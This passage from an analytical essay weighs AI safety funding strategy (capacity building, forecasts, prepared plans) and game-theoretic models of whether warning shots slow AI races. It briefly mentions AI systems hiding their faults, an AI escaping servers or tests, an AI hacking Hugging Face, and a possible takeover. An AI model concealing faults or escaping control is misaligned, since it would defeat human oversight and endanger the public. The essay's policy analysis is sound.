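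The advice to build capacity first depends on growth that could not last. At these rates, unused capacity would multiply several hundredfold by 2050. A small field can grow by 40% a year for a while, but growth slows once it has recruited most of the people who are easy to interest. Slower growth weakens the case for delaying direct work. The results also depend on the chance of AGI in the next few years, which is very low in the fitted curves. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a higher chance would call for more direct work at the start.

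The model is less informative about alarms. Because K includes money, the model cannot compare saving with training people. The published results also leave the alarm out. When a user switches it on, the direct work in place when AGI arrives is

C + (f · K/T) · T

where f is the share of capacity that the funder can use after the alarm and T is the lead time. The two Ts cancel, so a month's warning is worth as much as two years'. That cannot be right for research in which each step depends on the last. The model also uses the same f for capacity as for money, 10% by default. A trained team could probably drop its other projects within days, so the true share may be much higher for people than for money, which would make capacity more valuable.

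### Why some direct work should not wait

The argument for building first is older than this model. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that people working on distant risks cannot see far ahead clearly, so they may study the wrong danger or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much when done decades early, while early work that helped the field grow or improved its direction might be worth ten times as much. He made an exception for research that attracts newcomers. One reader went further, arguing that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about research.

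Cotton-Barratt added a reason to do direct work early. Many people will have time to prepare for AI that comes late, but only those working now can prepare for AI that comes soon. He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done on it. An extra unit of work is then worth 1 divided by that total, so work on a neglected scenario counts for more. This gives

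value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = P × N × R

P is how likely "soon" is compared with "later". N is how relevant today's work would be to "soon" compared with "later". R is how much work "later" would eventually receive compared with "soon". Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford gave median estimates of 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on "soon" is about three times as valuable as one on "later", even though "soon" is less than a quarter as likely.

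A second version assumed that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost to a field today is still a 1% boost decades later. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median answer was that "later" had received three times as much. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, which makes work on "later" about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two versions.

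Each of these estimates came from at most eight people, who disagreed widely. Combining their most extreme answers gives a first ratio from 0.12 to 153. The structure of the argument is more useful than its results, because anyone can enter newer numbers. "Soon" meant the period up to 2035, and the median Metaculus forecast for AGI now falls well before that, so "soon" is at least as likely as "later". With P at 1 and the other estimates unchanged, the ratios become 15 and 3, and both versions favour preparing for early AGI. Much of the old case for putting off direct work therefore no longer holds, at least for people who accept that forecast.

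Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, does not accept such an early date and defends investments that pay off slowly. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. He sees about a one-in-five chance of such AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to pay off loses only a fifth of its expected value. One of his examples is AI governance, which he had not heard of when Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, described it to him about ten years ago. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. In an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at early AI is more concrete and more neglected, but still wanted a balanced portfolio.

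A funder who accepts the Metaculus median would discount the same five-year project by more than half. Such a funder would probably prefer to build capacity that is ready sooner, for example by moving experienced officials or engineers into safety work instead of paying for doctorates.

### What better forecasts are worth

Since so much depends on dates, a funder might consider paying for better forecasts. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated the value of better forecasts by comparing two beliefs, with median AGI dates of 2027 and 2039. He found the best spending plan for each belief, then calculated how much a funder would gain by switching from the plan for the wrong belief to the plan for the right one.

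Cook's summary gives a gain of 40% for a funder who moves from the later date to the earlier one and 20% for the opposite move, but his detailed figures reverse the order. Moving to the earlier date raises utility from 0.178 to 0.213, or 20%, while moving to the later date raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, or 35%. The detailed figures are probably right, because Cook also found that funders who wrongly feel sure that AGI is near have the most to gain. In the capacity model, the gains are about 18% for moving to the earlier date and 45% for moving to the later one. A funder who uses up its capacity too early loses all the growth that capacity would have had.

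Only funders who turn out to be wrong get these gains. A funder who is 95% sure of the later date sees a 5% chance of gaining 20%, so it should expect to gain only about 1% from perfect information. Cook also found little or no gain when a funder's confidence in either date shifted by less than ten percentage points.

Forecasting research is therefore worth a lot only if it can overturn a confident belief. An alarm might do that for free, but it would come late, and by then a funder could redirect only the people and money it already had.

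### What outside money does to savings and staff

After a real alarm, governments, companies and new donors would probably spend heavily on safety. The main spending model does not include this money. Cook and Corlouer ran preliminary experiments with a predictable flow of new funders and doubted that it would change their advice much. A surge of money straight after an alarm differs from that flow because it would arrive just when the funder planned to spend its savings.

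Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, the value of an extra dollar is 1 divided by total spending. Suppose safety funding jumps from $1 billion a year to $10 billion. A saved dollar would then achieve a tenth of what it would have achieved before. The new funders would also have $9 billion to spend and little idea where to spend it. Advisers who made that money 1% more effective would do as much good as an extra $90 million. This is the main reason to think capacity might be worth several times as much as savings after an alarm.

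Crowding can also happen without an alarm. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which AI research isn't fully automated until 2045. In that scenario, the safety community has twenty more years to build up resources, but it might have few great opportunities to spend them if the field is crowded.

There are also reasons to keep some savings. Governments take months to approve budgets, and a funder with cash could pay for urgent work in the meantime. If the alarm convinces the funder but few others, not much new money will arrive and the savings will keep their value. Training people before the alarm also carries risks, since newcomers might ignore them or AI companies might hire them to build more capable systems. A funder can reduce the risk of losing them to AI companies by supporting people who are committed to safety work, but it cannot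 make them stay in it.

### Whether incidents would bring the effort anyway

An argument from 2026 suggests that some direct work is worth less than the value of 1 used in the illustration at the start. After an AI hacked Hugging Face, one writer on AI safety compared safety effort to a thermostat. Visible incidents make companies, governments and the public more worried, so they put more effort into safety. That effort makes incidents rarer, so worry falls and effort falls with it. On this argument, a funder who pays to prevent incidents removes some of the pressure on everyone else to pay.

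How much of the funder's work is wasted depends on how strongly others respond to incidents. Suppose each extra unit of total safety effort prevents incidents that would have led others to add half a unit. If the funder adds 3 units, total effort rises by 2, because others do 1 unit less. If the prevented incidents would have led others to add 2 units instead, the same 3 units raise the total by only 1. Such funding is mostly useless only if others respond very strongly to incidents, and nobody has measured whether they do.

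This problem affects capacity building less. Training people to advise governments does not make incidents rarer, so it does not reduce the pressure on anyone else. The same is true of research into how countries could verify an AI treaty, which the writer recommends funding along with policy advocacy.

A serious objection is that effort made after an incident may be a poor substitute for the effort it replaces. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, crises often lead to whatever policies are ready and look easy. A government might also spend money on helping society withstand AI accidents instead of preventing them. That spending would count as effort in the thermostat argument, but it would not replace research on controlling AI.

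Under the thermostat argument, effort also responds only to problems people can see. If AI systems learned to hide their faults, incidents would become rare and effort would fall while the danger grew. The writer accepts this, and also that the argument fails once AI can take over the world, because the next failure would then be a takeover instead of a warning. Nobody knows how near that point is. A funder that held back direct work in the hope of useful incidents would be relying on one happening before then, and on people not dismissing it as they dismissed Sydney's threats.

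Timing is another weakness of the argument. The writer concedes that responses to incidents can be late and jerky. Research that takes five years has to start five years before anyone needs it, and extra effort after an incident can't fully make up for a late start. The argument is therefore a weak reason to hold back on long research projects, and applies best to work that others could quickly do themselves, such as fixing faults in products already on sale.

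### Plans and staff prepared in advance

A written plan is a particularly cheap form of capacity. In the illustration, capacity with no other use is worth buying when the chance of a timely alarm exceeds 1 divided by the capacity's value per dollar after the alarm. If a dollar spent on planning yielded 20 units of value after an alarm, planning would be worthwhile at any probability above 5%.

Several writers have recently argued that plans do have high value. Chatham House, a London policy institute, pointed out in March 2026 that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. It advised governments and companies to prepare treaties, agreements and technical controls that they could adopt quickly. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, reaches a similar conclusion from the political scientist John Kingdon's account of how policy changes. Opportunities for major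 change are brief and unpredictable, and the groups that most shape new laws are those that already have proposals and know the people who can act on them.

Some advocates would prepare explanations as well as policies before an alarm. They argue that leading news outlets largely settle within two or three days whether an accident was one company's mistake or a sign of a wider problem. If so, researchers who wait for a full investigation will speak after most people have made up their minds.

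*You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* applies this advice to individual organisations. The title refers to the weeks before COVID-19 took over politics in most countries. The author wants each organisation to have a detailed list of what it will do if AI policy suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world. The checklist began as a memo for an event in early 2026, and some people told its author that planning based on it had helped them respond to the Hugging Face incident. This is encouraging, but these people already liked the idea, and the incident was much smaller than the one they had planned for.

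Governments also need people who can carry out a plan. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the jump in capability of Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning shot. It urges the Trump administration to hire more technical experts and standardise how officials evaluate open-source models before the next one. Without this preparation, officials facing another jump might have to choose between a crackdown and accepting the new model. Experts who could test the model quickly would give them other options, such as restricting only its most dangerous uses.

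Plans also go out of date. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies and core technologies may be different, and public opinion may have changed a great deal. A checklist that names today's officials and companies could be useless by then, so a funder that wants a usable plan has to pay staff to keep revising it after it is written.

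## Whether news of danger slows a race once it is out

After an alarm, a company racing to build AGI knows that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, and that its rivals have heard the same news. It might slow down because it has more to lose, or speed up because it fears what a careless rival would do. Researchers have built models of AI races that support each outcome, and in one of them the size of the disaster makes no difference.

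### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an influential early model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by another team at 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with a disaster.

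Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing safety slightly below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Disaster is therefore more likely when the race is closer or more hostile. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

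Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. Take two teams with μ = 0.5 and e = 1. If neither knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's average advantage is only about 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises to 83%. An incident that reveals how capable one company's AI has become could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if nobody learned anything about the danger from it.

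News about the danger has the opposite effect. If an alarm makes a disaster look twice as bad relative to winning, enmity halves, because losing to a rival now looks half as bad compared with a disaster. In the example with a lead of 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. But an alarm might instead show that making AI safe takes more work than expected. This is equivalent to a lower μ, because teams must give up more of their lead for the same protection. With two fully informed teams and an enmity of 1, halving μ raises the chance of disaster from 83% to 92%.

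### When the cost of a disaster cancels out

A worse disaster makes teams more careful in that model because the winner's own precautions determine how likely the disaster is. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the end of a race, when two rivals each have a system ready and must decide whether to deploy it. Let V be the value of the prize, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each rival, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are

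Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A company deploys if leading is better than following, and the difference is

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Tan assumes that if one company waits, the other will deploy an equally risky system. Both companies would suffer the disaster equally, whichever of them caused it, so its cost does not affect either company's choice between deploying and waiting.

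Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of failure is 10%, deploying costs nothing, and the second company gets nothing. If a disaster costs 1,000, deploying is worth 90 − 100 = −10 and waiting is worth −100. If a disaster costs 5,000, deploying is worth −410 and waiting −500. Deploying is better by 90 in both cases, even though its expected value is negative.

Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a company with no rival would refuse to deploy but a company with a rival deploys anyway. In the example, the region covers every prize below 111 if a disaster costs 1,000, and every prize below 556 if it costs 5,000. An alarm that raises only the expected cost of a disaster therefore makes the race look worse to everyone but doesn't change what they do.

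The result changes when a company thinks that its own system is safer or riskier than its rival's. If S is zero, the advantage of deploying becomes

L − F = π_self · V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". The table shows, for the same example, the advantage of deploying when the rival's chance of failure is 10%.

| Company's estimate of its own failure chance | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 5,000 |
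|---|---|---|
| 8% | 112 | 192 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 |
| 12% | 68 | −12 |

After the alarm, a company that thinks it is slightly safer than its rival has more reason to hurry, because the alarm raises the expected harm from the rival's extra 2% chance of failure. Tan argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified taking part in the race in roughly this way. Any number of companies can each believe they are the safest, and an alarm would speed all of them up.

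Tan does not discuss the case in the bottom row, but it follows from the same formula. A company that thinks it is the riskier one, perhaps because its own AI caused the incident, prefers to wait once a disaster costs more than 4,400. So the cost of a disaster affects the decision only through the difference between the chance of disaster if the company deploys and the chance if it waits. An alarm slows a company that thinks waiting would make a disaster less likely, and speeds up one that thinks waiting would make it more likely.

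An alarm may also raise the estimated probability of failure, which reduces the advantage of deploying because a company cannot collect the prize after a disaster. If both companies' chance of failure rises from 10% to 40%, that advantage falls from 90 to 60. An advantage of 60 is still a strong reason to deploy unless deployment is expensive.

Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. One way is to require each company to post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit must be posted in advance because nobody would be left to collect a fine after an existential disaster. In the example with equal failure chances, a company that expects to lose 900 whenever its system proves unsafe no longer gains anything by going first. Another way is to share the prize. If the second company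 received half, neither would have a reason to hurry. Bova and colleagues studied a related pledge, in which companies promise to donate much of any enormous profits from AI, and found that joining is rational more often when the race is more dangerous. An alarm could therefore make such agreements easier to reach, even where it doesn't slow companies directly.

As evidence for the theory, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about existential risk. The speedup fits the cancellation effect, but it would also have happened if the people in charge had not believed the warnings. Only their response to an alarm that convinced them could distinguish the two explanations.

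### When a rival might hold back too

The assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless is reasonable in the last days of a race but much less so earlier. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat the rival's behaviour as a choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives up some risk reduction for speed. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

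A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the rival is already accelerating, the country gains the same amount and loses nothing extra, because both countries will lose c whatever it does. Tan's cancellation therefore also applies here, but only when the rival accelerates. The next table shows one country's payoff with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25.

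| Strategies | Cost of acceleration, c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. An alarm that raises c to 30 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains one too, so each country has to trust the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk great-power war and loss of control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that adding cumulative existential risks to a race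 could create conditions for cooperation.

An alarm usually carries the news that AGI is near as well as the news that it is dangerous. Abraham and colleagues' model can separate the two. In a version with many rounds, p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns per round while both hold back, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. If each country commits to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

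((1 − p)/p) · ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With c at 10, the second bracket is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint has to earn about 1.1 more per round than acceleration to be stable. If that chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. News that AGI is near therefore makes restraint harder. But with c at 30, the bracket is −10, and the same news makes restraint easier. At a 50% chance, restraint is stable even if acceleration earns almost 10 more per round. Nearness strengthens whichever motive was already stronger, so an alarm that makes AGI look close but only slightly more dangerous could be worse than no alarm.

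Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and find conditions under which a country should pause even if its rival never will. In their model, a country that races and wins loses control of its superintelligence 15% of the time. A country that pauses takes full precautions and never loses control, but is less likely to win. The result depends mainly on how bad it is to lose control, which is again called C and is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

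Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the model). By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, if C is above 1.6, a country's best response to a rival that pauses is to pause too. If C is above 8.9, pausing is its best response even if the rival races. Between these two thresholds, the countries face the same problem of trust as in the RAND model.

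The higher threshold exists because a country that pauses against a racing rival still wins 18% of the time. Pausing therefore lowers the risk of lost control from 15% to about 12%. If losing control is bad enough, this reduction outweighs the fall in the country's own chance of winning from 50% to 18%. But the model's "pause" is closer to slow and careful development. A country that really stopped work could not win at all, and the threshold would then disappear.

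If one country is well ahead, an alarm can affect the two countries differently. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both used the same strategy, and the alarm raises C from 0.5 to 2. Both race before the alarm, but afterward the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The risk of lost control still falls from 15% to 5%, but the leader's government would have a hard time defending the policy at home.

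Roussel and colleagues think C is rising and cite open letters, safety summits and opinion polls since 2023. These show that more people are worried, but not that any government considers losing control even 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, let alone nine times.

### Races in which companies can change speed

A real company can change speed during the race. It can slow down for a month, see what its rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of race, and was prompted by several AI company heads who called publicly that September for pacing development.

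Two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company's AI stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, there is a hazard rate of disaster, which may grow with the distance, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Before then, a company earns

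profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. When both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. When both pace, moving at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both pace. Racing together adds ten percentage points of growth, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard is below 10% a year. In general, mutual pacing can last when

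effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate at which racing, starting from the safe level, would be exactly as valuable as it is under a danger that grows during the race.

There is a second cutoff at (1 − g)α, which is 25% a year in this example. The two cutoffs divide races into three kinds:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Companies race; permanent pacing cannot last |
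| 10% to 25% a year | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above 25% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium; racing in every situation is not |

An alarm that raises companies' estimate of the hazard from 5% to 15% a year therefore makes pacing possible, but companies may still race. If the alarm raised the estimate to 30%, a company that was ahead would prefer to wait at the safe level for a while, even against a rival that never slowed down. It would lose 25 points of growth by moving at half speed, but would avoid a 30% yearly chance of losing everything.

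The risk of a shared disaster still affects the leading company's choice in this model because the leader alone determines the danger. A rival that is still behind, at or below the safe level, adds none. If the leader waits, no danger arises before the rival catches up, and in the pacing equilibrium the rival then slows down too. When the companies are level and one will race regardless, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, as in Tan's model.

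In the middle range, a company's choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which the leader expects its rival to race forever. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races, even though the difference is only 1.5%. If the leader expected the rival to pace after catching up, it would slow down at once. Common knowledge of the danger helps, but the companies must also expect each other to choose pacing, and an alarm does not guarantee that they will.

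An alarm may also come too late to slow the race, even if the same alarm might have worked two years earlier. If capabilities are already far above the safe level, pausing means a long wait during which existing systems remain dangerous and profits stop growing. If the gap is large enough, companies keep racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead them to pace.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies that pace can then move faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cutoff falls from 10% to 5% a year when the hazard above the safe level is constant. So if a funder speeds up safety research before an alarm, a less frightening alarm can get companies to pace. The model treats g as fixed, however, so it doesn't show how much raising g would cost.

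### Hidden progress

Companies often have more capable systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting each company see its rival's progress only after a lag. A company can then race in secret while its rival paces, and by the time the rival notices, the company has a lasting lead.

Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any lag if the hazard is at or above the higher one. Between the cutoffs, it can last only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 30% a year, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 8 months if the believed hazard is 12% a year and about 22 months if it is 15%. Secrecy is therefore less of an obstacle to pacing after a more alarming event.

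The companies could also shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators work inside them and report on unreleased systems, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Their model probably understates the value of such evaluators, because it assumes that a system poses no danger until it is released. An AI that escaped from a company's own servers could be dangerous before any customer had used it.

Fudenberg and Koh's finding that transparency can help seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that knowing teams' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so a team that learns where its rivals stand can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding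 up in the first place. Transparency therefore helps if companies can still react to what they learn.

Near the end of a race, companies may have no time to react. Tan expects reliable monitoring to slow a race while both companies know that neither can deploy soon, but to speed it up once one learns that the other is about to deploy. A company about to lose everything might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a share of the prize for whoever comes second.

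### How much one company's restraint achieves

Most of these models have two players, and restraint is harder with more. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, going from two fully informed teams to five raises the risk from 83% to 92%, with μ and e as before. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect when companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. They also find a critical number of companies above which all of them keep racing, even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, Dziuda says this is because a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

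An alarm could convince every company in a crowded industry that AGI is a bad bet and still not stop any of them. But in the model, if one company can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A vague promise would not be enough, because the company could quietly change its mind.

A government might respond to an alarm by restricting the computing power available to each company. In the model, this delays AGI, but with few companies in the race it could make a catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives, because companies with fewer resources may cut back on safety as well as speed.

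In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the value of a common rule. In the model, three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and keep that share fixed throughout a takeoff period. This period runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Moving slowly gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

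In Gan's model, racing companies use 50% of their computing power for capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Gan took the race figures as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the commercial reward for speed at the level that would make companies race that fast. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on those inputs and on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

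The gap between 18 and 69 months arises because a racing company requires a larger benefit before it will accept another month's delay. Gan measures this benefit as the reduction in cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing company requires 0.083, or 33 times as much, mostly because it fears losing customers to a rival that arrives first.

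If only one company adopts the common rule's pace, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Without a limit on speed, spending more on safety also achieves less than it could. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, but companies would use part of the extra protection to race faster, raising capability research to 75%.

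Gan's results can be used to estimate the effect of an alarm, although Gan does not model one. Suppose companies at first believe that racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, and an alarm convinces all of them that it is 75%. Gan reports results for both figures, but adjusts the reward for speed so that companies race equally fast in each case, which hides the effect of the news. If the reward stays the same instead, a month's delay prevents almost five times as much hazard after the alarm as before it, so the companies slow down until further delay is no longer worth it. Gan's figures imply that they would then spend between 0.33% and 3.1% of their computing power on capability research, and that the chance of catastrophe would be between 12% and 33% instead of 75%.

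That is a very large response for companies that have made no agreement. It happens because each company's own research creates a third of the danger, whether or not that company wins, so each can make itself safer by slowing down. The size of the effect shouldn't be taken too seriously, because companies in the model choose one research share and never change it, and delay is valuable mainly because safety knowledge keeps growing. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, Gan's method could no longer explain why companies race at 50%, because slowing down can then add almost as much danger through longer exposure as it removes through better safety research.

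### Whether restraint lowers the risk

The source of the disagreement between Tan and the others is whether a company that holds back makes a disaster less likely. Tan assumes that it does not, because a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. On that assumption, even a much worse disaster would give a company no reason to hold back. In Gan's model, holding back directly removes some of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it lowers the risk if the rival needs time to catch up, and does so for longer if the rival then holds back too.

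The right assumption probably changes during a race. Years before AGI, rivals need time to catch up, can watch each other's releases and can respond to a slowdown by slowing down too. In the last weeks, two companies may each have a finished system and no time to find out what the other is doing. An early alarm is therefore more likely to slow the race than a late one. It also leaves governments time to make restraint binding, which matters most when there are so many companies that one slowing down alone would make little difference.

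Tan's argument is strongest when the danger comes from whichever system a company deploys first. If training and testing are themselves dangerous, every company that continues adds to the risk, as in Gan's model, so a company can reduce the risk by stopping. An AI escaping during a test would be evidence of this kind of danger, so an alarm that began that way would give companies a better reason to slow down than an accident with a finished product would.

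An alarm could still speed up a company that thinks its rivals are reckless, because the company may conclude that its own restraint would raise the risk. Before an incident, every company can believe it is the careful one. A credible investigation afterwards might show that they all share the same weakness, which would remove the saviour premium, the extra value a company places on winning because it thinks it is safer than its rivals. If the investigation blamed one careless company, it could encourage the others to race ahead of it.

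## How the expectation of an alarm changes a race beforehand

Companies and governments that expect an alarm can act on that expectation for years before the alarm comes. Some may wait because they expect to know more soon. Others may hurry because they expect the alarm to bring a freeze and want to be ahead when it does. Some may also put off safety work until the alarm comes. Economists have studied similar reactions to other technologies and to natural resources, but a brief search for AI race models from 2025 and 2026 that include an anticipated alarm or freeze found none. The argument therefore relies on related models and on evidence about oil, coal and fish.

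### The value of waiting for news

Waiting has an option value when a decision is hard to reverse and useful information will arrive later. Suppose a company has an AI system that will earn 100 if it is safe and lose 300 if it is not, with a 20% chance that it is unsafe. Deploying it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Suppose also that any danger would set off an alarm within a year. A company that waits can deploy only if no alarm sounds, which is worth 80 a year from now, or 73 today at an interest rate of 10%. The option value of waiting is the difference between 73 and 20, which is 53. If the alarm caught only half of unsafe systems, waiting would be worth 45, still more than the 20 from deploying now.

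A rival reduces the value of waiting. If the company earns nothing after a rival deploys an equally risky system first, but also loses nothing from the rival's accidents, it should wait as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 73%. If an accident would cost the company 300 no matter who caused it, the threshold falls to 40%, because waiting no longer protects it from an accident caused by the rival.

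*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states can learn by waiting. Each state gains knowledge of a technology at random, moving through three levels. At any time it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deployment is safe only at the third level. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −e, where e again measures enmity.

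Suppose both states are at the second level. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning once the technology is safe, so waiting is worth −e/2. If a state tries the weaker version instead, the attempt ends the race with probability a, which includes a probability d of causing a disaster. The attempt removes a share a of the expected loss e/2 but adds a risk of d, so both states wait when

a · e ≤ 2d

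If a is 10% and d is 1%, the states wait when losing the race is at most a fifth as bad as a disaster. The speed of learning does not affect this condition, because these states care about how the race ends, not when. A state that considers losing bad enough will therefore not wait, even if the news is certain to come eventually.

A state that has fallen behind gains less from waiting, because its rival will probably reach the safe level first. Stafford and colleagues find that such a state gambles on its risky version when enmity is high and that version has a decent chance of working. It does so because it has to win before its rival learns how to deploy safely. If enmity is only moderate, or its technology is poor, it holds off until it catches up.

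### News that comes only from use

In these examples, the news arrives whether or not anyone deploys the technology. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies the opposite case, in which news comes only from using the technology. Several players can use a new technology that fails either rarely or often, and they find out which only when something breaks. The paper's example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery. After such batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350.

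Keller and Rady find that when several players can test a technology, they will try one that a lone player would consider too risky, even though each would rather leave the testing to the others. If one player uses it and nothing breaks, everyone becomes a little more optimistic. Others may then start testing too, and the first player learns from their results. This prospect leads players to test earlier than they would alone, although there is no prize for being first.

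If an alarm could come only from deployed AI systems, and every company waited for it before deploying, it would never come. Some company would have to deploy first, and Keller and Rady's result suggests that one might do so earlier than it would alone. But their model may understate the harm of going first, because a breakdown harms only the player whose machine fails, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone. They also mention a model by Décamps and Mariotti in which two firms consider an irreversible investment while a public signal may reveal that the investment is bad. That is closer to an AI alarm, since the bad news can come before either firm invests.

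Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculate how long a whole economy should wait before adopting a new technology. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If it comes, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the harm in those sectors ranges from one to five times their output. By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

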